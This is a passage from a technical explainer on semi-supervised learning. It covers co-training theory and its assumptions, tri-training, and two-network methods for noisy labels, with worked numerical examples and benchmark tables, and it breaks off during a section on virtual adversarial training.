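Calling every page negative would have given an error of 22%. Co-training reduced the combined classifier's mistakes from about 29 to 13 per test set, a large gain for 12 labels. Nearly all the improvement was in the page classifier. Blum and Mitchell suggest that the link classifier improved less because links contain few words, which may not be enough to express the target accurately. If so, the links were not a sufficient view, and co-training worked even though one of its assumptions was false.

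The experiment used one set of pages and one category, and Blum and Mitchell called the results preliminary. They did not run self-training on the same pages, so the results can't show how much of the gain came from having two views and how much from using pseudo-labels.

The theorem does not fully explain the result either. In the proof, a weak classifier labels the examples in a single step, and independence makes its mistakes look random. The algorithm instead runs for many rounds and picks the examples on which each classifier is most confident. Wang and Zhou point out that picking examples this way is not guaranteed to work better than picking them at random, because a classifier's confidence may be unreliable.

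### Bounding error by disagreement

Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, derived a guarantee from how often the two classifiers disagree, which practitioners can measure without labels. They also assumed conditional independence. Their motivating example was a phrase such as "the old bridge" and the sentence around it, which may be roughly independent once the type of phrase is known.

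Their classifiers are partial, meaning that they can leave an example unlabeled, and the error rate counts only the examples they label. This matters for classifiers that are reliable but rarely apply. Suppose that a rule labels only 2% of pages and is always right about them. If random guesses between two equally common classes were used for the other 98%, its error would be 49%, barely better than chance. The bound therefore gives some justification for labeling only part of the data, as co-training does when it selects confident predictions.

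To see how disagreement limits error, suppose that course pages and other pages are equally common and that each classifier is wrong on 10% of each class. Of 100 pages that the link classifier labels as course pages, 90 really are course pages. By conditional independence, the page classifier mislabels 10% of these, or nine. It also correctly rejects nine of the other ten, so the two classifiers disagree on 18 of the 100 pages.

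Those 18 disagreements include all of the page classifier's mistakes on the 90 real course pages, so its error on course pages is at most 18/90 = 20%. Without labels, the number of real course pages is unknown, but Dasgupta and colleagues prove that it is at least the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, 82 − 18 = 64. This gives a bound of 18/64 ≈ 28%, which is valid but well above the true error of 10%.

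In general, take the examples to which the link classifier gives a certain label and on which the page classifier has an opinion. Let a be the share on which the page classifier agrees and d the share on which it disagrees. With high probability, the page classifier's error on the class with that label is at most

(d + ε)/(a − d − 2ε),

where ε allows for sampling error. The denominator must be positive for every label. This excludes the trivial pair of classifiers that call every email spam, because they never predict the other label and so provide no evidence of agreement about it.

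The value of ε falls as the number of unlabeled examples grows and rises with the number of bits needed to write down the two classifiers. For a pair that takes 1,000 bits and a confidence of 95%, 100,000 unlabeled examples per predicted label give ε = 0.06. This raises the bound in the example from 28% to 46%, while a million examples per label bring it down to 33%. Complex classifiers therefore need a lot of unlabeled data for the bound to be useful, but no labels. The bound also holds for all pairs of classifiers at once, so a learner can search for a pair that agrees well without invalidating the bound.

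Agreement can show how to divide the examples into classes, but not what to call them. If both classifiers swapped the names "course page" and "other page", they would agree just as often. A few labeled examples are enough to assign the names. Darnstaedt, Simon and Szorenyi (2011) asked how much of this reduction in labels comes from the unlabeled data. They calculated how many labels a purely supervised learner would need under the same independence assumption, and attributed part of the reduction to the assumption itself.

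### When both classifiers make the same mistakes

The bound fails if the classifiers' mistakes coincide more often than independence allows. Suppose again that each classifier mislabels 100 of 1,000 pages, split evenly between two equally common classes. If the mistakes are independent given the label, both classifiers are wrong on 10 pages, and each is wrong alone on another 90. They disagree on 180 pages. As the overlap grows, the disagreement falls while the error stays the same. Ignoring sampling error, the formula gives:

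| Pages that both mislabel | Disagreement | Calculated bound on error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (independent mistakes) | 18% | 28% | 10% |
| 50 | 10% | 12.5% | 10% |
| 60 | 8% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 (identical mistakes) | 0% | 0% | 10% |

With 50 shared mistakes, the bound is still above the true error, but only because it was loose to begin with. With 60, it is below the true error. In the last row, the classifiers agree on every page, and the formula gives the same result as for two perfect classifiers.

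The mistake is in the step that used independence. Of 100 pages that the link classifier labels as course pages, 90 still are. But in the last row, the page classifier gets all 90 right, because it misses only course pages that the link classifier also misses. It also wrongly accepts the other ten. Its results on these 100 pages therefore can't be used to estimate its error on course pages in general.

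Shared mistakes can easily arise on the web. A research seminar's page may list a schedule and readings, and links to it may contain the words "fall seminar", so it looks like a course in both views. More unlabeled pages of this kind would increase agreement between the views without correcting the label. A random sample of 100 pages labeled by hand would contain about ten of the mistakes in the last row.

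## How independent must the two views be?

Blum and Mitchell's theorem and the disagreement bound of Dasgupta and colleagues both require conditional independence, which rarely holds exactly in real data.

*Analyzing the Effectiveness and Applicability of Co-training* (Nigam and Ghani, 2000) tested how much the division into views matters for text. Algorithms that used a natural, independent split of the features did better than algorithms that ignored it. Without a natural split, algorithms that made an artificial one could still outperform those that used none.

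Artificial splits are most likely to work when text is redundant. Suppose a page contains six words that would each identify it as a course page, and each view gets a random half of the vocabulary. The chance that all six words land in the same view, leaving the other with none, is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. With only two such words, it is 50%. Redundancy makes each view sufficient but does not make the views independent, because "midterm" and "exam" still tend to occur on the same pages. If co-training works on such splits, a condition weaker than independence must be enough.

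### Weak dependence

Abney (2002), in *Bootstrapping*, proposed one such condition, weak rule dependence. Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004), in *Co-Training and Expansion*, restate it in terms of sets. Let S₁ be any set of page texts and S₂ any set of link texts, and consider only positive examples, here course pages. Independence requires Pr(S₂|S₁) = Pr(S₂). Weak dependence requires only that

Pr(S₂|S₁) ≥ α · Pr(S₂), for some α above zero.

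If 20% of all course pages have links that mention chemistry and α is 0.1, then at least 2% of the pages in any group of course pages must have such links, even if every page in the group is for a history course.

Weak dependence is a stronger condition than it looks. Suppose the page classifier recognizes only 1% of course pages, and the link learner trains on the links to those pages until it rejects at most 1% of them. By weak dependence, it then rejects at most 1%/0.1 = 10% of the links to all course pages. In a single step, the link learner has gone from training on 1% of the class to recognizing at least 90% of it. Under full independence, it would recognize 99%.

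If the two views are conditionally independent given the label, one step of co-training is sufficient, so this condition can't explain why practical co-training runs for many rounds. It also excludes any data in which some page texts never occur with some link texts of the same class.

### Expansion

Balcan and colleagues replace weak dependence with expansion. In their analysis, a classifier is either confident that an example is positive or has no opinion. Let S₁ and S₂ now be the sets of page texts and link texts on which the two classifiers are confident. The positive examples are ε-expanding if every such pair of sets satisfies

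Pr(exactly one is confident) ≥ ε · min[Pr(both are confident), Pr(neither is confident)].

For example, suppose ε is 0.2, both classifiers are confident on 10% of course pages, and neither is confident on most of the rest. Then, on at least 2% of course pages, exactly one classifier must be confident. That classifier can label these pages to train the other.

Without such pages, co-training would stop even if many course pages were still unrecognized, so the condition is close to necessary. It is not strictly necessary because it applies to every possible pair of sets, and pairs that fail to expand do no harm if they never arise during training. In *A New Analysis of Co-Training*, Wang and Zhou (2010) later described co-training as label propagation over both views together and derived a condition that they present as both sufficient and necessary.

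Expansion is a stricter condition than connectivity in the bipartite graph of page texts and link texts. If the course pages form two separate components, the classifiers can be confident on all of one and none of the other, so ε is zero. If a single rare page joins the components, ε is above zero but tiny. Graph theorists use almost the same measure, conductance, to describe how easily a random walk leaves a region.

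### Following one label through twenty clusters

In an example from Balcan and colleagues, the texts in each view form clusters, and each positive cluster in one view occurs with only three in the other. Page clusters might be groups of courses with similar vocabulary, and link clusters groups of similar phrases. The learners assume that everything in a cluster has the same label.

A small version has 20 page clusters and 20 link clusters, each numbered from 0 to 19. Page cluster i occurs with link clusters i, i + 1 and i + 5, starting again at 0 after 19, and all 60 combinations are equally common. One labeled course page belongs to page cluster 0. In each round, both learners train on all the examples that at least one of them recognized in the previous round.

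| After round | Page clusters recognized | Link clusters recognized | Course pages recognized in at least one view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 15% |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 35% |
| 3 | 7 | 12 | 60% |
| 4 | 18 | 12 | 90% |
| 5 | 18 | 20 | 100% |
| 6 | 20 | 20 | 100% |

In the first round, the link learner learns link clusters 0, 1 and 5. In the second round, the page learner adds page clusters 4 and 5, which occur with link cluster 5, and four others that occur with link clusters 0 or 1. Page cluster 0 never occurs with 17 of the 20 link clusters, so weak dependence fails, but one label is still enough for the whole class.

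The pattern of connections matters as much as their number. If page cluster i occurred with link clusters i, i + 1 and i + 2 instead, the label could spread only slowly around the circle, and it would take ten rounds to recognize every course page. With 2,000 clusters in each view, it would take 1,000 rounds, whereas 11 would be enough if the recognized share doubled every round. Balcan and colleagues note that a random graph with three connections per cluster expands with high probability, so the connections do not need careful design.

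Expansion can hold even when the views are almost copies of each other. In another of their examples, each view is a list of d measurements, and the positive class is a rectangular region. The second view copies the first, except that one randomly chosen measurement is drawn again from within the region. With ten measurements, at least nine are the same in both views. The class still expands, with ε at least proportional to 1/d, so the guarantee requires more rounds as d grows. *Analyzing Co-training Style Algorithms* (2007) notes that iterative co-training therefore needs neither conditional independence nor weak dependence.

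### Why the recognized region grows by a constant factor

The proof tracks p, the share of positive examples on which both classifiers are confident. Early in training, p is smaller than the share on which neither is confident. Expansion then guarantees that exactly one classifier is confident on at least a share εp of the positive examples, so the share on which at least one is confident is at least (1 + ε)p.

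Both learners train on this larger group. If each misses at most ε/8 of it, together they miss at most ε/4, and both are confident on the rest. The new value of p is therefore at least

(1 − ε/4)(1 + ε)p ≥ (1 + ε/2)p.

For ε = 0.2, this is 0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14 times the old value, so p doubles in about six rounds or fewer.

Once p exceeds the share of examples on which neither classifier is confident, expansion guarantees that the group with exactly one confident classifier is at least ε times as large as the group with none. After p passes one half, the share on which the classifiers are not both confident at least halves every 8/ε rounds until it reaches the target error.

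To reach a final error of ε_fin, the theorem requires a number of rounds on the order of

(1/ε) · log(1/ε_fin) + (1/ε) · (1/ρ),

where ρ is the probability that at least one initial classifier is confident on a random example. Halving ε doubles the number of rounds, while halving the final error only adds a fixed number. The dependence on 1/ρ is cautious. Since p grows by a constant factor, its logarithm would be enough, and starting with a tenth as many recognized examples would add a fixed number of rounds instead of multiplying them by ten.

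The theorem also requires the learners to be very accurate. In each round, they can miss at most ε · ε_fin/8 of their training distribution. For ε = 0.2 and a final error ε_fin of 5%, this is one example in 800.

### Learners that are never confident and wrong

This proof replaces a strong assumption about the data with one about the learners, which must be able to learn from positive examples alone and never label a negative one as positive. If the positive class is an axis-parallel rectangle, an algorithm can do this by returning the smallest such rectangle that contains all the positive examples so far. This rectangle always lies inside the true one, so it may miss positives but cannot include negatives. Few classifiers have a comparable guarantee. The naive Bayes classifiers in Blum and Mitchell's experiment did not, so the theorem does not cover their result.

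Under this assumption, only the positive class has to expand, which suits tasks such as finding documents on one topic, where the negatives are documents about everything else. Without the assumption, wrong labels spread along the same connections as correct ones, and in simulations by Balcan and colleagues, accuracy rose and then fell as training continued.

### A joint objective for both views

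Peltonen (2019), in *Multi-view learning for classification by Co-training, part 2*, points out that co-training does not optimize a joint cost function for all views of all the data. Each learner fits its own training set, and agreement is a by-product. Co-regularization makes agreement part of the objective. With f₁ and f₂ as the scores from the two views, it minimizes

(labeled error of f₁) + (labeled error of f₂) + λ · (squared weights) + μ · Σ (f₁(x₁) − f₂(x₂))²,

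where the final sum is over the unlabeled examples. The constant λ discourages large weights, and μ sets the price of disagreement.

Suppose the target score is 1 for a course page and −1 for any other page, and each expression has its own weight. A labeled course page contains "syllabus" and has "course info" in its link. An unlabeled page contains "handouts" and has the same link text. With squared error, λ = 0.1 and no disagreement penalty (μ = 0), "syllabus" and "course info" get weights of 0.91, and "handouts" stays at 0. With μ = 1, "course info" falls to 0.84 and "handouts" rises to 0.76, so "handouts" now raises the page classifier's score even though the unlabeled page never received a pseudo-label.

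The squared penalty also makes the problem easier to solve. Finding the two linear classifiers that fit the labels and agree on the most unlabeled examples is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. With the squared penalty and linear scores, the objective above is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum.

Co-regularization works badly when one view is uninformative. Suppose the unlabeled page contains "syllabus" but the link to it has the text "click here", a phrase used in links to so many kinds of page that its weight stays at 0. The penalty then pulls the correct weight of "syllabus" down from 0.91 to 0.48.

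### What a single view lacks

Sridharan and Kakade (2008), in *An Information Theoretic Framework for Multi-view Learning*, measure how much information about the label a single view lacks. The conditional mutual information I(Y; X₂|X₁) is the average drop in the label's entropy when someone who knows the first view also sees the second. They assume that this quantity, and the same quantity with the views exchanged, are each at most some small number η. Their condition does not restrict what else the views have in common, so links and pages may share a subject, template or author.

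Pinsker's inequality implies that the best classifier using one view has an error rate at most √(η/2) above that of the best classifier using both, where η is the missing information, measured with natural logarithms. If η is 0.005, the error rate is at most five percentage points higher. Cutting η to a quarter of its value only halves this bound.

The bound can be loose. Suppose the page text always determines the label, while the link text determines it for 98% of pages and leaves two labels equally likely for the other 2%. The links then lack 0.02 × ln 2 = 0.014 units of information about the label. The bound allows an extra error of 8.3%, but the true extra error is 1%.

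The same inequality limits how far apart the two views' best predictions can be. With two classes, the predicted probabilities differ by at most √(2η) on average, or ten percentage points for η = 0.005. A learner can therefore use unlabeled examples to reject pairs of classifiers that disagree much more than this, then use labeled examples to choose among the rest. This justifies co-regularization without assuming conditional independence.

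However, a small η does not guarantee that a second view is useful. If the second view is a copy of the first, η is zero, but neither learner gains any information from the other.

### Checking views and making new ones

Checking the two original assumptions takes many labels, but co-training is meant for situations where labels are scarce. A practitioner can check whether each view is sufficient by training a supervised classifier on it alone, and can compare the views within each class to see whether one predicts the other. Suppose "course info" appears in the links to 40% of course pages with "handouts" and 20% of those without. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 80 labeled course pages of each kind. Because 22% of the pages in Blum and Mitchell's collection were course pages, finding that many would mean labeling more than 700 pages, compared with the 12 labels used in their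 experiment.

Multimodal data, such as video with sound, come with separate views, but each view may not be sufficient to predict the label. The sound of speech and the movement of the lips both indicate which word a person is saying, but whether "nice work" is sarcastic may depend on the tone of voice, which is missing from a transcript. Forcing a text classifier and a sound classifier to agree would then weaken the better one, as in the "click here" example above. The views can also stop matching for part of a recording, for instance when the camera shows the audience while the speaker continues.

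When there is only one view, splitting it is not always worthwhile. Ng and Cardie (2003), in *Weakly Supervised Natural Language Learning Without Redundant Views*, compared methods on a language task with no natural feature split. Self-training and a version of expectation-maximization that also selected features both did better than co-training. They were also less sensitive to their settings, which helps when there are few labels for tuning. Nigam and Ghani's finding that artificial splits can help therefore does not hold for every task, and co-training on an artificial split needs to be compared with self-training on the undivided features.

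## What do several learners gain from disagreeing?

In co-training, the learners make different mistakes because they use different views. Learners that share one view can also make different mistakes if they use different algorithms, settings or samples of the labeled data. Wang and Zhou's analysis covers both cases and requires the learners to disagree enough relative to their error rates, regardless of why they differ.

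Suppose two spam filters each mislabel 20% of emails. If they mislabel the same emails, neither can correct the other. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of emails. With only two labels, exactly one filter is right whenever they disagree. The first filter is wrong and the second right on half of these emails, or 16% of the total.

The first filter now trains on 1,000 correctly labeled emails and 1,000 random emails with pseudo-labels from the second. The expected number of mismatches depends on the rule it learns:

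| Rule for the first filter | Mismatches with correct labels | Mismatches with pseudo-labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its old rule | 200 | 320 | 520 |
| A copy of the second filter | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| The correct rule | 0 | 200 | 200 |

Training moves the first filter away from its old rule, but the filter could fit the data as well by copying the second filter as by learning the correct rule. A different view or algorithm helps because it can prevent the first filter from reproducing the second one's mistakes.

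Wang and Zhou's condition therefore concerns the disagreement d that remains between the retrained first learner and the original second one. At most ε₂, the second learner's error rate, of this disagreement can be the second learner's mistakes, so d − ε₂ is a cautious estimate of what it can teach. After one round with l labeled and u pseudo-labeled examples, the first learner's error is, with high probability, at most

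ε₁ · √(1 + u/l) − (u/l) · (d − ε₂),

where ε₁ is its initial error rate. With the numbers above and d = 32%, the bound is 28.3% − 12% = 16.3%, an improvement on 20%. With d = 25%, it is 23.3%, which guarantees nothing. In general, d > ε₂ + ε₁/2 is enough, or 30% here.

Checking this condition requires labels because it depends on the error rates. Wang and Zhou also prove that two classifiers with 20% error rates can disagree on anywhere from 0% to 40% of examples. So suitable pairs exist even with a single view, but the result doesn't guarantee that a given pair of algorithms will produce one.

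### Why progress stops

Each round trains one learner on the other's labels, so their predictions tend to become more alike. Wang and Zhou prove that after enough rounds, the learners and the disagreement between them stop changing much. Because some pseudo-labels are wrong, the distribution of the training data converges to one that differs from the true distribution, and more rounds do not remove the difference. If the disagreement falls close to zero, further rounds may reduce accuracy.

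They tested this on Blum and Mitchell's course pages and three single-view datasets, averaging 100 runs for each setting. With only 12 labeled course pages, disagreement between the classifiers rose in the first few rounds, as each learned more of the task from its own view, and then fell. In the other settings, disagreement mostly fell or leveled off, and where it leveled off, the error rates did too.

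Another experiment used only the words on the course pages. It paired a support vector machine, which looks for a wide gap between the classes, with either naive Bayes or a neural network. The support vector machine both improved more and disagreed more when paired with naive Bayes. This fits the theory, but the partners were different algorithms, so disagreement may not be the only reason for the result.

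### Tri-training

With two learners that disagree, something has to decide which one to trust. An earlier algorithm by Goldman and Zhou used repeated cross-validation, which is slow and unreliable with few labels. Zhou and Li (2005), in *Tri-training*, added a third learner instead, so that two can label an example for the third whenever they agree. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw three bootstrap samples from the labeled set, each the size of the original and drawn with replacement, and train one learner on each.
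2. For each learner, find the unlabeled examples on which the other two agree, and use their shared prediction as the pseudo-label.
3. Estimate how often the two are wrong when they agree, and apply an acceptance test to the new pseudo-labels.
4. If the set passes, retrain the learner on the labeled examples and the new pseudo-labels. Return the previous round's pseudo-labeled examples to the unlabeled set.
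5. Repeat until no learner changes, then classify new examples by majority vote.

Agreement makes pseudo-labels more reliable only if the learners make different mistakes. Suppose two learners each have an error rate of 20%. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 64% of examples and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%, and about 6% (4/68) of the agreed labels are wrong. If both are wrong on 16% of examples, they agree on 92%, and about 17% (16/92) of the agreed labels are wrong.

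*Strong Baselines for Neural Semi-supervised Learning under Domain Shift* (2018) also calls diversity the most important condition. It describes a variant in which, when two learners agree on a label, the third uses it only if it disagrees. Skipping the examples on which all three agree makes training more efficient.

With neural networks, bootstrap samples may not be the main source of diversity. *Investigating Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms in Text Datasets* (2024) compared ways of drawing the three models' labeled samples on four text datasets with 90% of the examples unlabeled. On every dataset, giving all three models the entire labeled set produced scores within 0.3 points of those from standard bootstrap samples. Random differences in training probably made the models differ enough without bootstrapping.

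### The acceptance test

The test uses a result by Angluin and Laird about learning from labels that are flipped at random. Let m be the size of the training set and η the share of wrong labels. A learner that minimizes mismatches with these labels reaches an error of at most ε, with high probability, if

m = c/(ε²(1 − 2η)²),

where c depends on the number of candidate functions and the required confidence. Rearranging gives c/ε² = m(1 − 2η)², so the guaranteed error falls whenever m(1 − 2η)² rises. This quantity is the number of correct labels that would give the same guarantee. At η = 10%, 300 labels are worth 192 correct ones, and at η = 50% they are worth none. The learner does not need to know η exactly. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) shows that an upper bound estimated from the data is enough to keep the required sample size of the same order.

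In tri-training, the labeled examples stay the same from round to round, and the test treats them as correct. If the number of pseudo-labels rises and the number of wrong ones falls, then m rises and η falls, so the guaranteed error must fall. For n pseudo-labels with an error rate of e, the acceptance test is therefore

n(new) > n(old) and e(new) · n(new) < e(old) · n(old).

Suppose the previous round used 200 pseudo-labels with an error rate of 15%, so 30 were wrong. The new round has 400 with an error rate of 10%, so 40 are wrong and the set fails the test. Tri-training then removes examples at random until fewer than 30/0.10 = 300 remain. A set of 299 has 29.9 expected mistakes and passes.

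| Pseudo-labels | Expected wrong labels | Share of the training set that is wrong | Equivalent number of correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 at 15% error | 30 | 10% | 192 |
| 400 at 10% error | 40 | 8% | 353 |
| 299 at 10% error | 29.9 | 7.5% | 288 |

The last column shows that the test is stricter than the theory requires. The full set of 400 would have lowered the guaranteed error by 26%, compared with 18% for the reduced set. It fails the test because the test depends only on the number of wrong labels, not on how many correct ones come with them.

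The error estimate is also a weakness. Tri-training calculates it as the share of labeled examples that both teachers get wrong, among those on which they agree. Each bootstrap sample misses about 37% of the labeled examples, so only about 14% are new to both teachers at the start, and none are once both have retrained. The estimate is therefore probably too low. Angluin and Laird also assumed that mistakes are random, but two teachers may agree on a wrong label because the example is misleading.

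*Revisiting Tri-training of Dependency Parsers* (2021) describes 2012 work by Guo and Li, who found problems with both the test and the error estimate. They tried two modified versions on 11 tasks with three learning algorithms each. One improved performance in 19 of the 33 cases and the other in 29.

The original version still worked well in Zhou and Li's experiments on standard datasets and web pages. According to *Tri-training*, the final vote was sometimes more accurate than a vote of three classifiers trained with the correct labels for all the unlabeled examples.

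### Why networks tend to fit correct labels first

With unreliable human labels, as with pseudo-labels, every example has a label but researchers do not know which labels to trust. Several methods for learning from unreliable human labels also train two networks, and they rely on networks tending to fit correct labels before wrong ones.

Suppose a training set contains 100 similar photographs of cats, 80 labeled "cat" and 20 mislabeled "dog". The network initially predicts "cat" with probability 0.5. The gradient of the loss is the prediction minus the target, so the correct labels push the shared prediction up with a total force of 80 × 0.5 = 40, and the wrong ones push it down with a force of 20 × 0.5 = 10. The forces balance when the prediction reaches 0.8, because 80 × 0.2 = 20 × 0.8. At that point, a correct label has a much lower loss than a wrong one.

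To reduce the loss further, the network has to use details that distinguish the 20 mislabeled photographs from the others. If the mistakes are random, each detail helps with only one or a few examples, so the network learns it slowly. But if someone labeled all the dark photographs "dog", darkness is a shared pattern and the network can learn it quickly.

In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary network on about 90,000 images of tissue in nine classes, with half the labels wrong at random. Its accuracy on correctly labeled test images peaked at 93.8% during training, then fell to 52.3% by the last five epochs.

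### Decoupling and co-teaching

Decoupling (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2017) trains two networks and updates them only on examples where their predictions differ. This avoids needless updates on easy examples. But the rule selects examples without checking their given labels, so mislabeled examples can still enter training.

*Co-teaching* (2018) introduced a method in which two networks select training examples for each other. In each batch, each network calculates its loss on every example and passes those with the lowest losses to the other network for training. The share it passes on depends on an estimate of the noise rate, the share of labels that are wrong. If the estimate is half, each network might pass on 64 examples from a batch of 128.

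If a network trained on its own selection, a wrong label it had already fitted would have a low loss, so the network would select it again and fit it more closely. Exchanging the selections can interrupt this loop. The second network receives the mislabeled example, but it started from different random weights and may still have a high loss on it. If so, it does not select that example for the first network. The exchange does not help if both networks have fitted the same wrong label.

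*Co-teaching* offered no theoretical guarantee and noted that earlier co-training theory would be very hard to transfer to this setting. Low loss is only one possible sign of a correct label. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) lists alternatives, such as averaging an example's loss over many epochs instead of using its latest value.

### Keeping the networks apart or making them agree

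Two networks that train on each other's selections become alike, as Wang and Zhou's analysis would suggest. Co-teaching+ (2019) tries to prevent this by combining the rules of Decoupling and co-teaching. It finds the examples on which the networks disagree, and each network then selects those with low losses for the other to train on. The disadvantage is that fewer examples remain. If the networks disagree on 30 examples in a batch of 128 and each selects half of those, each trains on 15.

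JoCoR (2020) instead encourages two networks to agree. Their shared loss adds both classification losses to a penalty for making different predictions, and both networks train on the examples where this total is low. This assumes that the networks are more likely to agree on an example if its label is correct. But the penalty can also favor an example with a wrong label. Suppose both networks give one example's label a probability of 0.4, while for another example the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The classification losses add up to 1.83 in both cases, so the penalty makes JoCoR select the first example over the second, even though both networks consider the first example's label more likely wrong than right.

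DivideMix (2020) treats examples with suspicious labels as unlabeled instead of dropping them. It fits two bell curves to the losses, one for probably correct labels and one for probably wrong ones, and uses them to split the examples into two groups. It then removes the labels from the suspicious group and trains on both groups with MixMatch, a semi-supervised method. As *SelectMix* (2025) points out, DivideMix builds on the same idea as co-teaching, but it does not need to know the noise rate. If a mislabeled example ends up in the probably correct group, though, training still treats its label as correct.

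### What the comparisons show

Ma and colleagues compared these methods using two kinds of artificial noise. Symmetric noise changes labels at random, with every wrong class equally likely. With input-dependent noise, the chance or type of mistake depends on the image. They created it by using a classifier's predictions to choose a plausible wrong label for each image, but they drew the chance of a mistake at random, so difficult images were no more likely than easy ones to be mislabeled.

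The table shows accuracy on the tissue images with 50% noise, averaged over three runs. "Early stopping" means choosing the epoch with the highest accuracy on a separate set that also had noisy labels.

| Method | Symmetric, early stopping | Input-dependent, early stopping | Input-dependent, last five epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.0% | 76.3% | 56.5% |
| Co-teaching | 87.7% | 89.6% | 86.5% |
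| Co-teaching+ | 92.3% | 81.3% | 66.1% |
| JoCoR | 90.0% | 71.1% | 54.5% |
| DivideMix | 90.2% | 88.4% | 82.4% |

Stopping training at the right time worked at least as well as any of the two-network methods when the noise was symmetric. Co-teaching and DivideMix had a clear advantage with input-dependent noise, while forcing the networks to disagree or agree was less successful. But at 20% input-dependent noise, none of the four methods beat ordinary training with early stopping, which reached 93.4%. Ma and colleagues also helped co-teaching by giving it the true noise rate.

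All the methods failed at 90% noise, but the symmetric version of that test may be impossible to pass. Under Ma and colleagues' formula, 10% of the images in each class keep the correct label and 11.25% get each of the eight wrong ones. The correct label is less common than any wrong one, so the usual reason for a network to fit it first no longer applies.

Co-teaching's advantage also depends on how the wrong labels arise. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) degraded photographs of animals and vehicles, for example by lowering the contrast, and had four classifiers label them. They gave each photograph the label from one of the four, chosen at random. They compared the result with an older benchmark, in which weak classifiers label undamaged photographs. All the networks in the following table trained on the undamaged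 photographs.

| Source of wrong labels | Noise rate | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak classifiers | 10.8% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 69.2% |
| Snow added | 19.4% | 78.9% | 84.3% | 67.6% |
| Weak classifiers | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| Low contrast | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% | 45.2% |
| Random pixel noise | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |

At about the same noise rate, co-teaching was slightly better than ordinary training on the older benchmark and about 16 points worse on the new ones. Islam and colleagues attribute this to "attractor classes", which collect wrong labels from many other classes. With random pixel noise, the share of photographs labeled "frog" rose by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the photographs with that label showed frogs.

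This misleads low-loss selection. If "frog", one of ten classes, started with 10% of the labels, it now has about 32%, and the other nine average about 7.6% each. A network that had learned only these frequencies would have a loss of 1.14 on a "frog" label and 2.58 on a typical other label. Low-loss selection would therefore select "frog" labels more often, though most of them are wrong. Both networks would have the same bias, so exchanging their selections would not correct it.

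The DivideMix results are harder to interpret. Even with 10.8% noise, DivideMix was about 15 points less accurate than ordinary training, so attractor classes can't be the only cause of its low accuracy at higher noise rates.

Rare classes cause a related problem, because a network takes longer to learn them and their correct labels can have high losses. On skin lesion images with 20% input-dependent noise, Ma and colleagues found that co-teaching discarded every correctly labeled example of two rare classes early in training and ended with zero accuracy on both. Its overall accuracy in the last five epochs was 73.1%, compared with 80.0% for ordinary training. Ma and colleagues improved semi-supervised methods on medical images with real labeling errors by making three changes, one of which was to set a separate selection threshold for each class.

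On those real errors, which came from sources such as community health workers and automatic readings of X-ray reports, two single-network methods had the best average accuracy. One changes the loss function so that wrong labels have less influence, and the other limits updates to the parameters that seem to be fitting wrong labels.

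## How does consistency under perturbation work?

Tri-training and co-teaching train two or three networks to get predictions that differ. Consistency regularization needs only one network, because it compares predictions on altered copies of the same input. Laine and Aila (2016), in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, described a simple version, the Π-model, which treats each image as follows:

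1. Alter the image at random, for example by shifting it slightly and adding noise, and compute the class probabilities z.
2. Alter the original image again, with new random choices, and compute a second set of probabilities, z̃.
3. Penalize the squared difference between z and z̃. If the image has a label y, add the cross-entropy for that label.

Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, makes the two passes differ even more. For a batch of |B| images and C classes, the loss is

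L = −(1/|B|) · Σ ln z[y] + w(t) · (1/(C|B|)) · Σ ‖z − z̃‖²,

where the first sum covers the labeled images, the second covers all images, and w(t) sets the weight of the penalty at time t. Because the random changes make the two predictions differ, the penalty has a gradient, unlike a soft pseudo-label equal to the model's own prediction.

### Why constant predictions are a risk

A network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 for every image has a consistency penalty of zero, so its only loss comes from the labeled images. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images. If 4,000 of them have labels, about 8% of each batch is labeled, and the network's loss averaged over the batch is 0.08 × ln 10 ≈ 0.18.

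A useful network might give the right class a probability of 0.9 in one pass and 0.6 in the other, with the rest going to one other class. Its labeled loss averages 0.08 × 0.31 = 0.025, and its squared difference is 0.018. With w = 1, its total loss is 0.043, compared with 0.18 for the constant network. But if w is above about 9, the constant network has the lower loss.

Early in training, the network has learned little from the labels, so even a much smaller consistency weight w can favor constant predictions. Laine and Aila therefore raised w from zero over the first 80 epochs. They found a slow increase very important, because otherwise the network easily got stuck in a "degenerate solution" that did not classify the images meaningfully.

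Entropy minimization and hard pseudo-labels also penalize predictions split evenly between the classes, but only the labeled loss penalizes a network that confidently classifies every image as a cat.

With 4,000 labels, the Π-model reduced the error on CIFAR-10 from 34.9% to 12.4% when both it and the supervised baseline used small shifts and mirroring. But the baseline was weak. Laine and Aila note that Sajjadi and colleagues reached an error of 13.6% with supervised training alone, using a different network and much more extensive augmentation. Adding unlabeled images to that stronger baseline reduced the error only to 11.3%.

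### Finding the most disruptive small change

Most random changes to an image's pixels hardly affect the prediction, so they provide little to learn from. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, instead looked for the small change that affects it most. Let p(x) be the predicted probabilities for image x, and let r be a change to its pixels. The effect of r is

D(r) = Σ pₖ(x) · ln[pₖ(x)/pₖ(x + r)],

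summed over the classes k. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two predictions are identical and positive otherwise. The task is to find the r that maximizes D(r) without exceeding a length of ε.

In ordinary adversarial training, which uses labeled images, the gradient of the labeled loss shows which way to change the pixels. That does not work here, because D(r) has its minimum at r = 0 and its gradient there is zero. The curvature has to show the direction instead. For small changes,

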